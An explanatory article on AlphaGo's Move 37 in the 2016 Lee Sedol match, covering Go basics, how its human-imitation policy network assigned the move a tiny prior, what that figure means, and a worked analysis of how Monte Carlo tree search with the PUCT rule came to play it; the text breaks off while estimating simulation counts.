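# Move 37 and AlphaGo's search over a network trained on human Go games

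## Go, AlphaGo and the network trained on human games

DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014, built AlphaGo, a computer program that plays the board game Go. In March 2016, AlphaGo won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a professional with 18 international titles. The second game is famous for AlphaGo's move 37, which commentators almost unanimously said no human would play (Dean, 2026, *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*). DeepMind's engineers put the chance of a human choosing it at about one in ten thousand. That estimate came from one of AlphaGo's components, a neural network trained to predict human players' moves. People have since cited the move as evidence that a search guided by an imitation of humans can find strong options that humans almost never pick. How good this evidence is depends mostly on how AlphaGo worked, and a little on Go itself.

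### The game

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines, which makes 361 points. Black starts, and a stone never moves once it is down. A player captures a stone, or a connected string of stones, by occupying every empty point next to it, and then takes it off the board. Players mainly aim to wall off empty points, called territory. In a 9 by 9 example from the British Go Association's *How to Play*, Black has surrounded 15 points and captured one stone, for a total of 16. White has surrounded 17 points and wins by one.

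When players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and starts with a handicap of up to nine extra stones on the board. Amateur grades are based on this handicap, with one grade worth about one stone. Stronger amateurs hold "dan" grades, which count upwards, so a 6 dan usually beats a 1 dan. Professionals have a separate dan scale.

Players number the lines from the nearest edge of the board, which is the first line. Early in the game most stones go on the third line, which is good for securing territory along the side, or on the fourth, which gives more influence over the centre. Players usually consider the fifth line too high, because the opponent can slip in underneath with a stone on the third. All About Go's *The Game Phases* defines the shoulder hit, a common move, as a stone that diagonally approaches an enemy stone on the third line. An ordinary shoulder hit therefore lands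 on the fourth line, but Move 37 was a shoulder hit on the fifth.

Go is hard for computers because it has so many possible sequences of moves. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, gives about 250 legal moves per turn and about 150 moves per game, compared with 35 and 80 for chess. Looking just four moves ahead already means considering 250^4 sequences, or nearly four billion. Looking to the end of the game means considering roughly 10^360, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe, so no computer will ever list them all.

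Chess has the same problem on a smaller scale. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, handled it by searching a limited number of moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions with a handcrafted formula. Nobody had managed to write such a formula for Go. In *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) name the difficulty of writing one as the most frequently cited reason Go is hard for computers. One stone can decide whether a large group lives or dies, so two boards that look almost identical can have opposite winners. Before AlphaGo, the best programs played at the level of strong amateurs.

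AlphaGo makes the search smaller by focusing mostly on a few moves per turn instead of all 250, and by judging positions partway through a line of play instead of following every line to the end.

### Predicting the human move

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each legal move in a position, and a policy network is a neural network that computes those probabilities from the board. In one position, it might give one move 45% and another 20%, and spread the remaining 35% over a couple of hundred others. An even split over 250 moves would give each 0.4%. AlphaGo's search starts from these probabilities before it has examined anything, so the probability the network gives a move is called its prior probability, or prior.

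Most legal moves are bad and get a tiny prior, and together these moves make up the tail of the distribution. Silver, Huang and colleagues show the network's output for one position from an informal game against Fan Hui, then the European champion, and print a number only where the prior exceeds 0.1%. A move with a prior of one in ten thousand (0.01%) would have no number in that figure.

The AlphaGo paper calls this component the supervised learning (SL) policy network because it learned from examples with a known answer. "Human-imitation policy network" is a more descriptive name, since the network predicts which move a human player would choose. In DeepMind's popular account, *AlphaGo*, Silver and Hassabis (2016) described it less accurately, writing that the policy network narrows the search to the moves "most likely to lead to a win". The network ranks moves by how likely a human is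 to play them, which matches how likely they are to win only to the extent that the humans play well.

The examples came from the KGS Go Server, where people play online. DeepMind took 160,000 games between players graded 6 to 9 dan, which gave 29.4 million positions, each paired with the move the human made. It set aside one million positions for testing and trained on the other 28.4 million, adding every rotation and reflection of each board. The players were strong but mostly amateurs. In the 35.4% of games played with a handicap, White started out behind and had reason to try moves that would be unsound between equals, and the training data included these moves too.

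Training adjusted the network's weights to maximise the logarithm of the probability it gave to the human's move. Suppose the network gave that move a probability of 2%. The natural logarithm of 0.02 is about −3.9, which serves as the score. Raising the probability to 20% improves the score to −1.6, so training nudges the weights that way, and other moves lose a little probability because the total must be one. If the network had given the move only 0.01%, the score would have been −9.2, a much heavier penalty. Over many examples, the best average score goes to a network whose probabilities match how often people play each move. If three in ten players would choose a move, its ideal probability is 30%.

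Nothing in this objective concerns winning. The loser's moves counted for as much as the winner's.

The best version of the network gave the highest probability to the move the human had played in 57.0% of held-out positions. The best earlier result from another group was 44.4%. Strong players often have several reasonable moves to choose from, and other strong players cannot tell which one they took. Two years earlier, Maddison and colleagues had compared a forerunner of the network with one of their own group, a 6 dan player. The player guessed the human move in 52% of a random sample of positions, give or take 5.8 points, and the forerunner managed 55%. The human's move was among the forerunner's ten most likely in 94% of positions. Moves that a good imitator ranks low therefore do turn up in ordinary human games, though few of them can have been as unlikely as move 37.

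AlphaGo did not play with the network that scored 57.0%. That was a large network whose output DeepMind averaged over eight rotated and reflected copies of the board, which took about 55 milliseconds per position. The network in the program that beat Fan Hui took about 5 milliseconds and scored 55.4%. When the networks chose moves without any search, the more accurate one won 69% of its games against the faster one. But when DeepMind put the more accurate network into AlphaGo, that program won just 5% of its games against the normal version, because a search with limited time needs fast predictions.

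The program that played in Seoul was a later version still. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, which introduced AlphaGo's successor AlphaGo Zero, reports that the Seoul version had larger networks and trained them for longer. The 2016 paper gives 55.9% accuracy for a network of the same width, so about 56% is a fair guess for the network that rated move 37.

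For the AlphaGo Zero paper, DeepMind trained a newer network on the KGS games. It predicted 60.4% of the moves in held-out KGS games but only 54.3% of the moves in a collection of professional games. A network trained to imitate strong amateurs is therefore somewhat less accurate at imitating a professional like Lee Sedol.

Second, AlphaGo's network did not take the player's rank as an input, so its probabilities blend the moves of all players from 6 to 9 dan. The 2014 forerunner did take rank as an input, and it played better when set to imitate a stronger player. Against a fixed opponent, it won 49% of games at the 1 dan setting and 68% at 9 dan. Present-day imitation models also take rank as an input. *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* (2025) describes KataGo HumanSL, which takes both players' ranks and the date of the game as inputs, so it can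 estimate how unlikely a move is for a player of a given rank.

### Judging positions and searching

AlphaGo's second kind of network, the value network, estimates from a position alone who will win. It outputs a number from −1 (a sure loss for the player to move) to +1 (a sure win), with 0 for an even game. AlphaGo resigned when its overall evaluation of its best move fell below −0.8, which corresponds to a 10% chance of winning.

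AlphaGo also judged positions by rollouts, which are quick games played from the position to the end, with a simple policy choosing the moves for both sides. If Black wins 60 rollouts out of 100, the estimate for Black is 60%. The rollout policy predicted the human move only 24.2% of the time, but it chose a move in 2 microseconds, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network. Each rollout is badly played, but their average result still carries information. The value network and the rollouts together make up AlphaGo's evaluator, which scores the options under consideration.

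The value network learned from self-play, in which a program plays against versions of itself, rather than from human games. DeepMind started with a copy of the human-imitation network and had it play 1.28 million games against its own earlier versions. After each batch of games, training made the winners' moves more likely and the losers' moves less likely. After a day of this training, the copy beat the original in more than 80% of games when neither used search. DeepMind used the stronger copy to generate games for training the value network, but kept the original for the priors in the search because the program as a whole played better that way.

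Monte Carlo tree search joins these pieces. It builds a tree of possible continuations and puts more work into the moves that look best so far. Each simulation passes once from the current position down through the tree to a new position, which the program then evaluates. Suppose Black is choosing between moves A and B, and after a few dozen simulations A seems to win 55% of the time and B 50%. Most of the next simulations go to A, but some still go to B. If a strong reply to A then turns up several moves deep, A's average win rate drops and the search shifts toward B.

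On each turn, AlphaGo used the human-imitation network to assign priors to the moves in the current position. Each simulation then moved down the search tree, choosing at every step the move with the highest total of estimated value and a bonus. The bonus was larger for moves with high priors and shrank as a move collected visits. When a simulation reached a new position, AlphaGo scored it with the value network and with a rollout, gave the two scores equal weight, and used the result to update the average value of every move on the path. It added positions to the tree, with their own priors, once simulations had reached them often enough. When time ran out, AlphaGo played the move with the most visits. Silver, Huang and colleagues chose the visit count over the highest average because outliers distort it less.

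On the Elo scale, the gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger side wins. AlphaGo on a single machine was rated 2,890, compared with 1,929 for Crazy Stone, the strongest of the earlier programs. The version distributed over many machines was rated 3,140, and its 250-point advantage predicts that it would beat the single-machine version about 81% of the time. It actually won 77% of their games. The distributed version beat Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, the first time a program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. The version that played Lee Sedol five months later was rated 3,739.

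That version of AlphaGo had one part that imitated strong human players, another that estimated who was winning, and a search that used both. The first part gave a human about a one in ten thousand chance of playing move 37, but the program played it and won the game. What does it show that a program using a network trained on human games chose such a move?

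## Move 37 and what "one in ten thousand" measures

Lee Sedol lost the first game after trying an unusual opening. Michael Redmond, the 9 dan professional who commentated in English on DeepMind's broadcast, thought Lee wanted to throw the program off with something it had not seen before. In the second game, on 10 March 2016, AlphaGo played Black, and this time it was the one to open unusually. Kierulf (2016) listed the oddities the same day in *AlphaGo Don't Care*. Professionals always extend along the bottom first, but AlphaGo played move 13 at the top. Move 15 was a peep, a stone that threatens to cut two enemy stones apart. Players usually save that peep for much later and never play it before the extension at the bottom, which AlphaGo added only at move 29.

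With move 36, Lee put a white stone at Q11, on the right side. Go players name a point by a letter for its column and a number for its row, and Q11 lies on the fourth line from the right edge. AlphaGo answered with the fifth-line shoulder hit at P10, diagonally next to Lee's stone and one line further from the edge.

A shoulder hit presses the opponent down towards the edge. The opponent gets territory underneath, and the attacker gets influence over the centre. The higher the attacker plays, the more territory the opponent gets. Along a stretch of eight points, one extra line is worth about eight points. Pressing from the fifth line offers White a strip four lines deep, which human players thought was far too generous.

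When the move appeared on his screen, Redmond took it for a transmission error. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (Regan, 2016), a blog post written during the match, reports that Redmond thought P7 a more normal reply because it would have supported Black's stones at the lower right. Regan at first thought the move looked like a beginner's, since White could answer at Q10 and firm up the whole right side. In DeepMind's London office, Lucas Baker was explaining the games to colleagues. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Marc Lanctot, who helped build AlphaGo, recalls that Baker paused, then said he would not expect to see such a move in a human game. Baker and his colleagues spent the next hour or two trying to work out the program's plan.

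Lee spent more than 15 of his remaining 95 minutes on his reply. Regan writes that Lee felt he had to defend the area above, so he played P11 instead of Q10. Near the end of the game, AlphaGo pushed White's border on the right side two rows further back than the line White could have built by starting at Q10. Lee resigned after move 211. The American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016) quotes him as saying that he was "speechless" and never felt he was leading. He later told Google DeepMind that he had thought AlphaGo was a machine that merely calculated probabilities, but Move 37 changed his mind.

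### Where the number comes from

The number surfaced the next day in Redmond's recap of the first two games for the American Go E-Journal. He said that one of the programmers "dug into the files" and found that the possibility of playing the move was something like one in ten thousand. A day later, the broadcast of game three opened with a long discussion in which a member of the AlphaGo team explained how the move came about. Regan, who watched it, noted the "initial human probability" of P10 as 0.0001. After the match, Google wrote that, based on its data, move 37 "had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human".

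All of these come from DeepMind's reading of its program's records. DeepMind has not published the records or the network, so nobody outside the company can recompute the number. It is also a round number, and "something like" suggests that one in 7,000 or one in 15,000 might have been reported as one in ten thousand.

The three wordings differ in meaning. The number is the prior that the human-imitation policy network gave to P10, and Regan's wording is the closest to this. Redmond's sounds like the chance that AlphaGo would play the move, but AlphaGo does not pick its moves by drawing at random from these probabilities. Google's sounds like a measured fact about human beings.

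Given the position after 36 moves, the network estimated a probability of about 0.0001 that a player like those in its training data, who ranked 6 to 9 dan on the KGS server, would play next at P10.

The network's figure of one in ten thousand is an extrapolation from boards that look similar. Nobody could have counted how often humans play P10 in this position. Measuring a frequency that low to within about 20% would take around 25 cases of the move, and so about 250,000 games that had reached this same board. Boards almost never repeat thirty-six moves into a game, and this one included AlphaGo's unusual moves 13 and 15.

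The one-in-ten-thousand figure also doesn't measure the move's quality, because the network's training did not reward winning. Nor does it show that the move was new. Shoulder hits are common, but even a common kind of move gets a tiny probability in positions where players would not expect it. A move that nobody has played in a given position can get a high probability if it resembles what people play in similar ones.

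### One in ten thousand among 325 points

Black had 325 empty points available for move 37, so a player choosing at random would have picked P10 with a probability of 1/325, or 0.31%. That is about thirty times the network's estimate of the probability that a strong amateur would play there.

Move 37's low prior is less damning than it sounds, because the network concentrates most of the probability on a few moves and rates nearly every point on the board below chance. If the network used in the Lee match left as much probability outside its top ten moves as its 2014 forerunner did, the other 315 points shared roughly 6%, an average of about 0.02% each. Move 37 got half that average. The points just outside the top ten were surely above it, so a prior of 0.01% may well be ordinary for a point with nothing in particular to raise its probability.

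For the same reason, human players make very unlikely moves more often than once in 10,000 turns. Suppose 200 of the 325 points each had a prior of exactly one in ten thousand. A human would choose any given one of them once in 10,000 turns, but would choose one of the 200 about once in 50 turns, which is more than once per game. The true rate is lower because the real distribution is more uneven, and many points get far less than 0.01%. Still, if nobody has named the move in advance, a move with a prior of one in ten thousand is much less remarkable than it sounds. Google gave the same figure for move 78 of game four, which Lee played three days later.

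The moves in this tail are mostly useless, such as isolated stones on the first line, stones next to a solid enemy wall, and stones that the opponent can capture at once. Early in the game, a useless move is roughly as bad as passing. In a 2026 interview with Lantz, the American Go teacher Nate Morse puts the value of one full stone at about 14 points, and says that a one-point mistake is already almost severe at the level of Shin Jinseo, the world's top player. A typical tail move would therefore lose about as many points as a dozen such mistakes.

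A move can have a very low prior because it is bad and good players avoid it, or because players avoid it out of habit. The network cannot distinguish these cases because it learned only which moves people make. In the position after move 36, a few hundred points had tiny priors, so AlphaGo needed something besides the priors to identify P10 as worth playing.

### How far to trust a probability this small

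Silver and colleagues tested the network by its accuracy, which depends only on the move it rates most probable in each position. Its accuracy would have been the same if it had given P10 a probability of one in a thousand or one in a million.

Training only weakly corrects an error in any single small probability. Suppose people play a move once in 1,000 turns and the network gives it a probability of one in 10,000. This tenfold error worsens the logarithmic score that the network was trained to improve by about 0.0014 per position on average. Giving 20% to a move that people play 30% of the time worsens the score by about 0.028, twenty times as much. A network with limited capacity will therefore get the common moves right first.

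One could still check the network's small probabilities in aggregate. DeepMind held out a million test positions, most with a couple of hundred legal moves, which gives about 200 million predictions, nearly all of them tiny. If 50 million of these were one in ten thousand, humans should have played about 5,000 of those moves. A count far from 5,000 would show that the small probabilities were inaccurate.

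Even a perfect result on that test would be weak evidence about P10, because the test only checks an average. A network could assign a probability of one in ten thousand to each of 10,000 moves, including 9,990 that nobody would ever play and ten that people play one time in ten. The expected number of hits is exactly one, so the network passes, even though it underestimates those ten moves by a factor of a thousand. An imitation network can therefore be well calibrated over the tail as a whole and badly wrong about the few good moves in it, which are the ones that matter here.

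The network estimated how its training players would move, and they were mostly amateurs. A top professional might have been more likely than a KGS 6 dan to play P10, because professionals have a better feel for the centre, or less likely, because they have absorbed more of the conventions.

Professionals' reactions offer a rough check on the figure. Redmond said the move surprised him, and he was sure it surprised Lee too. Fan Hui, who had been advising DeepMind since his own defeat, said he had never seen a human play it. The move was certainly rare among professionals, but these reactions can't show how rare. Even if 300 professionals had looked at the board and all played elsewhere, that would show only that the true share who would choose the move was probably below 1%.

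KataGo HumanSL, the newer imitation model, could supply a second estimate. A user could have the model predict how a very strong player would have moved in the same position in early 2016, before anyone had seen AlphaGo play Lee. The result would still be a network's estimate of a tiny probability, with the weaknesses described above, but it would come from different training games and would not mix all the ranks together.

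The "one in ten thousand" figure is perhaps right to within a factor of ten, and even that is a guess. If the true figure was one in a thousand, the move was still less likely than if the point had been chosen at random. If it was one in a hundred, the move was a rare choice that one professional in a large room might have made, and the story would be much less remarkable.

### How good the move was

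AlphaGo's win is weak evidence that move 37 was good, because the program won four of the five games and was strong enough to win this one with an ordinary reply to Lee's stone. David Silver, who led the project, said in a 2020 interview that the move was brilliant and that the pattern it formed in the centre won AlphaGo the game. Regan had written the day after the game that the move, P10, "did not win the game", and pointed to an expert commentary in which Lee was ahead for several stretches afterwards. Redmond also thought that Lee had a good chance until the middle game, when Lee played a few slack moves and AlphaGo built up a lead almost unnoticed.

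Regan thought the damage was partly psychological. He compared it to Garry Kasparov's match against Deep Blue, in which Kasparov, by Regan's analysis, played 200 rating points below his usual form. Lee also spent much of his time on the reply, so he had to play the last quarter of the game at one minute per move, and he seemed to stumble there. A shocking move can unsettle an opponent and use up their time whether or not it is good.

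Professional opinion of the move changed quickly. On the day of the game, a user in emeraldemon's forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind* (2016) reported that Gu Li and other Chinese professionals had laughed at one of AlphaGo's moves and said a 4 or 5 dan professional would play it. The user suspected the move was the shoulder hit. This is hearsay, but it fits the general mood. Fan Hui also found the move odd at first, but after about ten seconds he saw how it connected with the 18 black stones already on the board, and he kept calling it beautiful. Kierulf similarly thought the shoulder hit made the early peep and the late extension work together, and noted that Black even ended up with ten points of territory there.

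In September 2016, DeepMind published Fan Hui, Zhou Ruiyang and Gu Li's long commentary on the match. Garlock (2016), in *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"*, quotes Fan as saying that they found the program's ideas "both exciting and inspiring". This praises AlphaGo's play in general and comes from a commentary DeepMind published on its own program, so it is weak evidence about a single move.

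AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) analyzes the game with KataGo, a later, stronger Go program. KataGo is free and open-source, was created by David Wu, and is far stronger than any human. It would have played the same shoulder hit, but only after one exchange of moves elsewhere.

How much this is worth depends on how good KataGo's judgement is. Morse thinks the program is within one stone of perfect play, and probably within seven or eight points over a whole game. It does make mistakes. Shin Jinseo sometimes rejects KataGo's recommendations in his commentaries, and in 2026 he won two of three games against it with a two-stone handicap. But Morse thinks Shin already reads tactics better than KataGo, and that KataGo's great advantage is in judging who is ahead. KataGo is probably at its most trustworthy on Move 37, because the move depends on that kind of judgement. It doesn't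 start a sharp fight that a player could calculate to the end, and the player has to judge whether the resulting shapes will be worth having fifty or a hundred moves later.

KataGo's agreement with AlphaGo is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated experts would be. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself and combines a network with a tree search, much as AlphaGo does. Programs this similar could share a preference for high moves that a perfect player would not have, though KataGo's results against humans make it unlikely that the preference is a bad one.

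KataGo's analysis is also less dramatic than the legend. Its estimate of who is winning hardly changes when Black plays P10, and it does not rate Lee's reply as a mistake. Black had other moves that were about equally good. Move 37 was a very good move, close to the best available, but it did not turn the game.

A recent KataGo network gives the shoulder hit a prior of about 25% before any search, about 2,500 times the figure from AlphaGo's human-imitation network for the same position. The priors differ because KataGo's network learned from strong programs' games, while AlphaGo's learned from people's. The "one in ten thousand" therefore depends on both the position and the training data.

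### Whether humans had played it before

Silver claimed more than the number supports. In the same interview, which Dharna and colleagues reprint, he said that Go players learn from a very young age to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line. He called AlphaGo's move "something new not in the domain of human knowledge of the game". Dharna and colleagues likewise write that the move defied centuries of conventional wisdom.

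At least one human liked to play that high. In the forum thread from the day of the game, the Go writer Robert Jasiek recalled that Takemiya Masaki, a Japanese 9 dan famous for building huge territories in the centre, had played reducing moves on the sixth line that gave the opponent territory on the fourth. Takemiya had also played the 5-5 point against a stone on the 4-4 point, counting from the corner. Those points are diagonal neighbours, so the 5-5 move is also a fifth-line shoulder hit, but in the corner instead of on the side. Jasiek thought Takemiya would have approved of move 37.

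Jasiek was writing from memory and named no games. But if he was right, humans already knew the idea of pressing from the fifth line for the sake of the centre, and hadn't seen that it was good on this board, against this stone. That is a smaller discovery than a new kind of move, but still a real one, since Redmond and Fan Hui knew the professional repertoire well and neither expected the move. Professional games are recorded and can be searched by pattern, so someone could check how often the shape appeared before 2016. The network's prior of 0.01% can't answer this, because we would expect the same figure whether humans had never played the move or had only never played it in a position like this.

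## How the search comes to play a move the human network rates low

AlphaGo's human-imitation network gave P10 a prior of 0.0001, but AlphaGo still played it. The published program has no special provision for surprising moves, so its search assigned simulations to P10 by the same rule as for every other move. A calculation with that rule shows roughly when a move with so small a prior gets its first simulation, and what must happen afterwards for the program to choose it.

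### One simulation

For every legal move in each position of the search tree, AlphaGo stores the prior, the number of simulations that have gone through the move, and the average value they returned. Values run from −1 to +1, and 0.10 means a 55% chance of winning. Each simulation has four steps, which Silver and colleagues call selection, expansion, evaluation and backup.

Selection starts from the position on the board. The program picks a move by the PUCT rule:

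a = argmax [ Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)) ]

"Argmax" means that the program takes the move a with the highest total in the brackets. The symbols stand for the following:

- Q(a) is the average value of move a so far, from the viewpoint of the player whose turn it is.
- P(a) is the prior of move a.
- n(a) is the number of simulations that have already taken move a.
- N is the number of simulations that have taken any move from this position.
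- c is a constant that sets the size of the bonus. The 2016 paper gives it as 5.

Everything after the plus sign is the bonus. Each visit to a move increases N, which slightly raises the bonus of every other move. The bonus of a move that the search is not visiting therefore keeps growing until that move outscores the rest.

The search's rule for choosing moves involves no randomness. A move with a prior of one in ten thousand gets no simulations until its bonus is large enough, and after that the number depends on its score. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (2017), a blog post about the role of chance in AlphaGo's play, instead counts the sampling of moves during the search as a source of randomness, which would give such a move about one simulation in every 10,000. Chance does enter through the rollouts, the timing of the parallel search threads, and a random choice among the eight rotations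 and reflections of the board whenever a network evaluates a position. Because the orientation is chosen at random, the 0.0001 for P10 was probably the network's output for one of the eight, and another might have given a somewhat different number.

The search picks White's replies by the same rule, with the signs of the values reversed, and continues in this way until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.

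Expansion adds that position to the tree once more than 40 simulations have reached it. The human-imitation network then supplies priors for the moves available there. This takes a few milliseconds, so a faster predictor based on small patterns of stones provides temporary priors until the network finishes. The program adjusts the threshold as it runs so that the network can keep up with new positions.

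AlphaGo evaluates a position on every simulation, whether or not it adds that position to the tree. Half of the score is the rollout result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so single simulations are very noisy and only their averages mean much. If the value network gives 0.10, the simulation returns 0.55 when the rollout wins and −0.45 when it loses.

Backup then updates the visit counts and averages along the path. Forty threads do all this at once. Each thread temporarily records three lost games against every move on its path, which steers the other threads toward different moves.

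AlphaGo plays the move its search has visited most. If that move does not also have the highest average value when time runs out, the version for formal matches extends the search. It also keeps the relevant part of the tree from one turn to the next and searches while the opponent thinks. If Lee's move 36 was one of the replies it was already examining, AlphaGo had begun searching the position that led to move 37 before Lee played.

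### The first visit

A move with P = 0.0001 and no visits has a bonus of 5 × 0.0001 × √N, or 0.0005 × √N. That comes to 0.05 after 10,000 simulations, 0.16 after 100,000 and 0.5 after a million.

For the move to get a simulation, this bonus plus the value assigned to an unvisited move must exceed the score of every other move. Suppose that one favourite has a value of 0.05 (a 52.5% chance of winning), a prior of 0.5 and nearly all the visits so far, and that unvisited moves count as 0. The favourite's own bonus is then about 2.5/√N, and the rare move gets its turn once

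0.0005 × √N > 0.05 + 2.5/√N.

Solving this for √N gives about 137, so the first visit comes after about 19,000 simulations.

Since all unvisited moves start from the same value, the search always tries the one with the highest prior first. By the time it tries P10, it has tried every point the network rated higher, using perhaps a couple of hundred of the 19,000 simulations.

The figure of 19,000 depends on several assumptions, one of which is the value of an unvisited move. The 2016 paper sets the visit count and total value of a new move to zero, which leaves its average undefined. The AlphaGo Zero paper by Silver and colleagues explicitly sets the average to 0, and the calculation assumes that AlphaGo did the same. This favors rare moves in an even game, because the search treats an unexamined move as keeping the game even. Some later programs treat unvisited moves less favorably. *Policy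 Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) describes AlphaZero, which extended AlphaGo Zero to chess and shogi, as using values from 0 to 1 and giving unvisited moves 0, so that an unexamined move counts as a sure loss.

The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | First visit after about |
|---|---|
| As above | 19,000 simulations |
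| The favourite's value is 0 | 5,000 |
| The favourite's value is 0.3, so Black is well ahead | 370,000 |
| All plausible moves have value 0.05 and share the visits in line with their priors | 26,000 |
| The constant c is 1 | 260,000 |
| The rare move's prior is one in 1,000 | 800 |
| The rare move's prior is one in 100,000 | 1.1 million |
| Unvisited moves count as −1 | 4.4 million |

How soon the search tries an unlikely move depends heavily on the value of the favourite. When AlphaGo is comfortably ahead, an unvisited move looks poor next to a known good one, so the search goes a long time without trying the moves the network rates low. When AlphaGo is behind, every known move has a negative value, and unvisited moves look better than all of them. With the favourite at −0.1, the search would try even a move the network rates at one in ten thousand within roughly 500 to 2,000 simulations.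 Go programs of this kind therefore search unlikely moves most when they are losing. Move 37 was a middling case, since it came early in a game that was still close to even.

The lower a move's prior, the more simulations the search needs before it first tries the move. If the favourite is no better than an unvisited move, that number is the ratio of the two priors, here 0.5/0.0001 = 5,000 simulations. If the favourite is clearly better, the bonus has to make up the gap in value, and since the bonus grows only with the square root of N, a prior ten times smaller can mean up to a hundred times more simulations before the first visit. The number is finite in both cases. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* raises the possibility that the move might never have come up in the search, since the AlphaGo paper does not appear to guarantee every legal move at least one evaluation. The selection rule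 does guarantee this for moves in the current position if time is unlimited, because √N grows without limit, but not if time is limited.

### After the first visit

AlphaGo plays the move with the most simulations, and a first visit is only one out of thousands. How soon the search returns to the move depends on the value from that visit.

Suppose first that the rare move is better, and that each simulation through it returns exactly 0.10, while the favourite stays at 0.05. After its first visit, the rare move scores 0.10 plus a bonus of 0.03, about 0.13, and the favourite scores about 0.07. The next two simulations also go to the rare move. By then the bonus hardly matters, because the rare move's value alone exceeds the favourite's whole score. At about 37,000 total simulations, the rare move has as many visits as the favourite, and AlphaGo would play it if the search stopped any time after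 that. The favourite doesn't get its next simulation until about 140,000, when the rare move has more than six times as many visits.

Now suppose the move is bad, as most moves in the tail are, and its first simulation returns −0.3. That visit halves its bonus, and its value is now 0.35 below the favourite's, so it doesn't get a second simulation until the search has run about two million in total. Simulating each bad move once takes little enough computation that the search can check the whole tail.

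If the rare move is exactly as good as the favourite, the search visits them in proportion to their priors, so the rare move gets one visit for every 5,000 that the favourite gets. After a million simulations the rare move has about 200 visits, so AlphaGo plays the favourite, which is the move people would play. KataGo's analysis rates other moves about equal to move 37 (P10), so AlphaGo's own estimate must have put move 37 at least slightly ahead of them.

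Noise in single simulations can make the search neglect a good move. If the value network gives P10 0.10 and rollouts win 55% of the time, the true average is 0.10. But the first simulation includes only one rollout, which loses 45% of the time. The move's average is then −0.45, and its second simulation comes only after about four million simulations. With the published constants and a prior of 0.0001, the search would drop a good move almost half the time because of one lost rollout. If the first rollout wins, the search keeps considering the move, but a couple of losses soon after can also delay its next simulation. This suggests that AlphaGo was lucky with move 37 or, more likely, that its real settings favored low-prior moves more than the calculation assumes.

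Good early results are not enough for the search to choose P10, because the first 40 or so simulations only average the value network's single evaluation of the position after P10 with quick rollouts, without examining White's replies in the tree. Once the position joins the tree, the search looks for White's best answer, and the value of P10 usually falls as it finds better ones. P10 had to stay ahead of the other moves after the search had examined replies such as Q10 and P11. Rare replies deeper in the tree are harder to find, since √N there counts only the simulations that reach that point, and this is how AlphaGo later missed Lee Sedol's move 78 in game four.

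### The temperature of 0.67

The paper lists one more constant that affects the priors, a "softmax temperature" β of 0.67. The prior the program stores is a modified version of the network's probability p, which the paper writes as p with β as a superscript. This notation can be read in two ways that give very different results.

On the first reading, the superscript is an exponent, and the prior is p^0.67. This raises small probabilities proportionally more than large ones: 0.0001 becomes 0.0021, about twenty times larger, while 0.5 becomes 0.63. Without further rescaling, the rare move gets its first visit after about 400 simulations. If the program also rescales the priors to add up to one, this count depends on the rest of the distribution. It is about 650 if the favourite has a probability of 0.5, nine other plausible moves share 0.44 and the tail shares the remaining 0.06.

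On the second reading, β is a temperature in the usual machine-learning sense. The network computes a raw score for each move, divides the scores by the temperature, and turns the results into probabilities with a function called softmax. Dividing by 0.67 is the same as raising the original probabilities to the power 1/0.67, about 1.5, and then rescaling them, which sharpens the distribution instead of flattening it. With the same favourite and the same tail, a probability of 0.0001 becomes about 0.000002, and the search first visits the move after about 20 million simulations.

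The word "temperature" favours the second reading. The AlphaGo Zero paper, which shares many authors with the 2016 paper, also uses the word this way when it raises visit counts to the power of one over the temperature. But the notation favours the first reading, because the formula in the 2016 paper has β as the superscript, and β is the standard symbol in physics for the inverse of a temperature, which multiplies scores instead of dividing them. The purpose of the priors also favours the first reading. Silver and colleagues explain the human-imitation network's success in the search by the "diverse beam of promising moves" that humans select. A flatter distribution makes that beam more diverse, and it would be odd to choose a network for its diversity and then sharpen its output.

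The exponent reading is very probably right. Move 37 is itself some evidence for it, because under the sharpening reading AlphaGo would have needed an implausibly long search to look at P10 even once. The exponent reading also makes the search less fragile, because a move with a raw probability of 0.0001 that loses its first rollout is tried again after 10,000 to 75,000 simulations, instead of four million.

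The 0.0001 that DeepMind's programmer found in the files may be the network's raw output, as Regan's phrase "initial human probability" suggests. If it is instead the prior stored after the exponent was applied, it already includes the flattening, and the figure of 19,000 stands.

All these constants come from the paper on the version that beat Fan Hui in October 2015, and DeepMind changed them before Seoul. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang et al., 2018) describes an automatic procedure that tested settings in games against a fixed version of the program and used the results to pick the next settings to test. It tuned the constants of the exploration formula, the temperatures, and the balance between value network and rollouts. In two rounds before the Lee match, the tuned version won 63.2% and 64.4% of its games against the version it started from. The new settings were "very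 different" from those DeepMind had chosen by hand, but the paper does not list them.

The procedure also gave more weight to the value network as development went on, and at some stage DeepMind made the balance depend on the move number, weighting the value network more heavily early in the game. If the Seoul version already did this, one lost rollout would have counted against P10 less than in the calculation above. The published constants give only the general shape of the search behind move 37, so nobody outside DeepMind can reconstruct it exactly.

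### How many simulations AlphaGo had

DeepMind has not published the number of simulations behind move 37, but it can be estimated from the search speed. Every simulation includes a rollout, and the 2016 paper gives a speed of about 1,000 rollouts per second per processor thread on an empty board. The single-machine version had 48 processors, so it could run roughly 50,000 simulations per second. DeepMind gave a round figure of 60,000 positions per second for AlphaGo.

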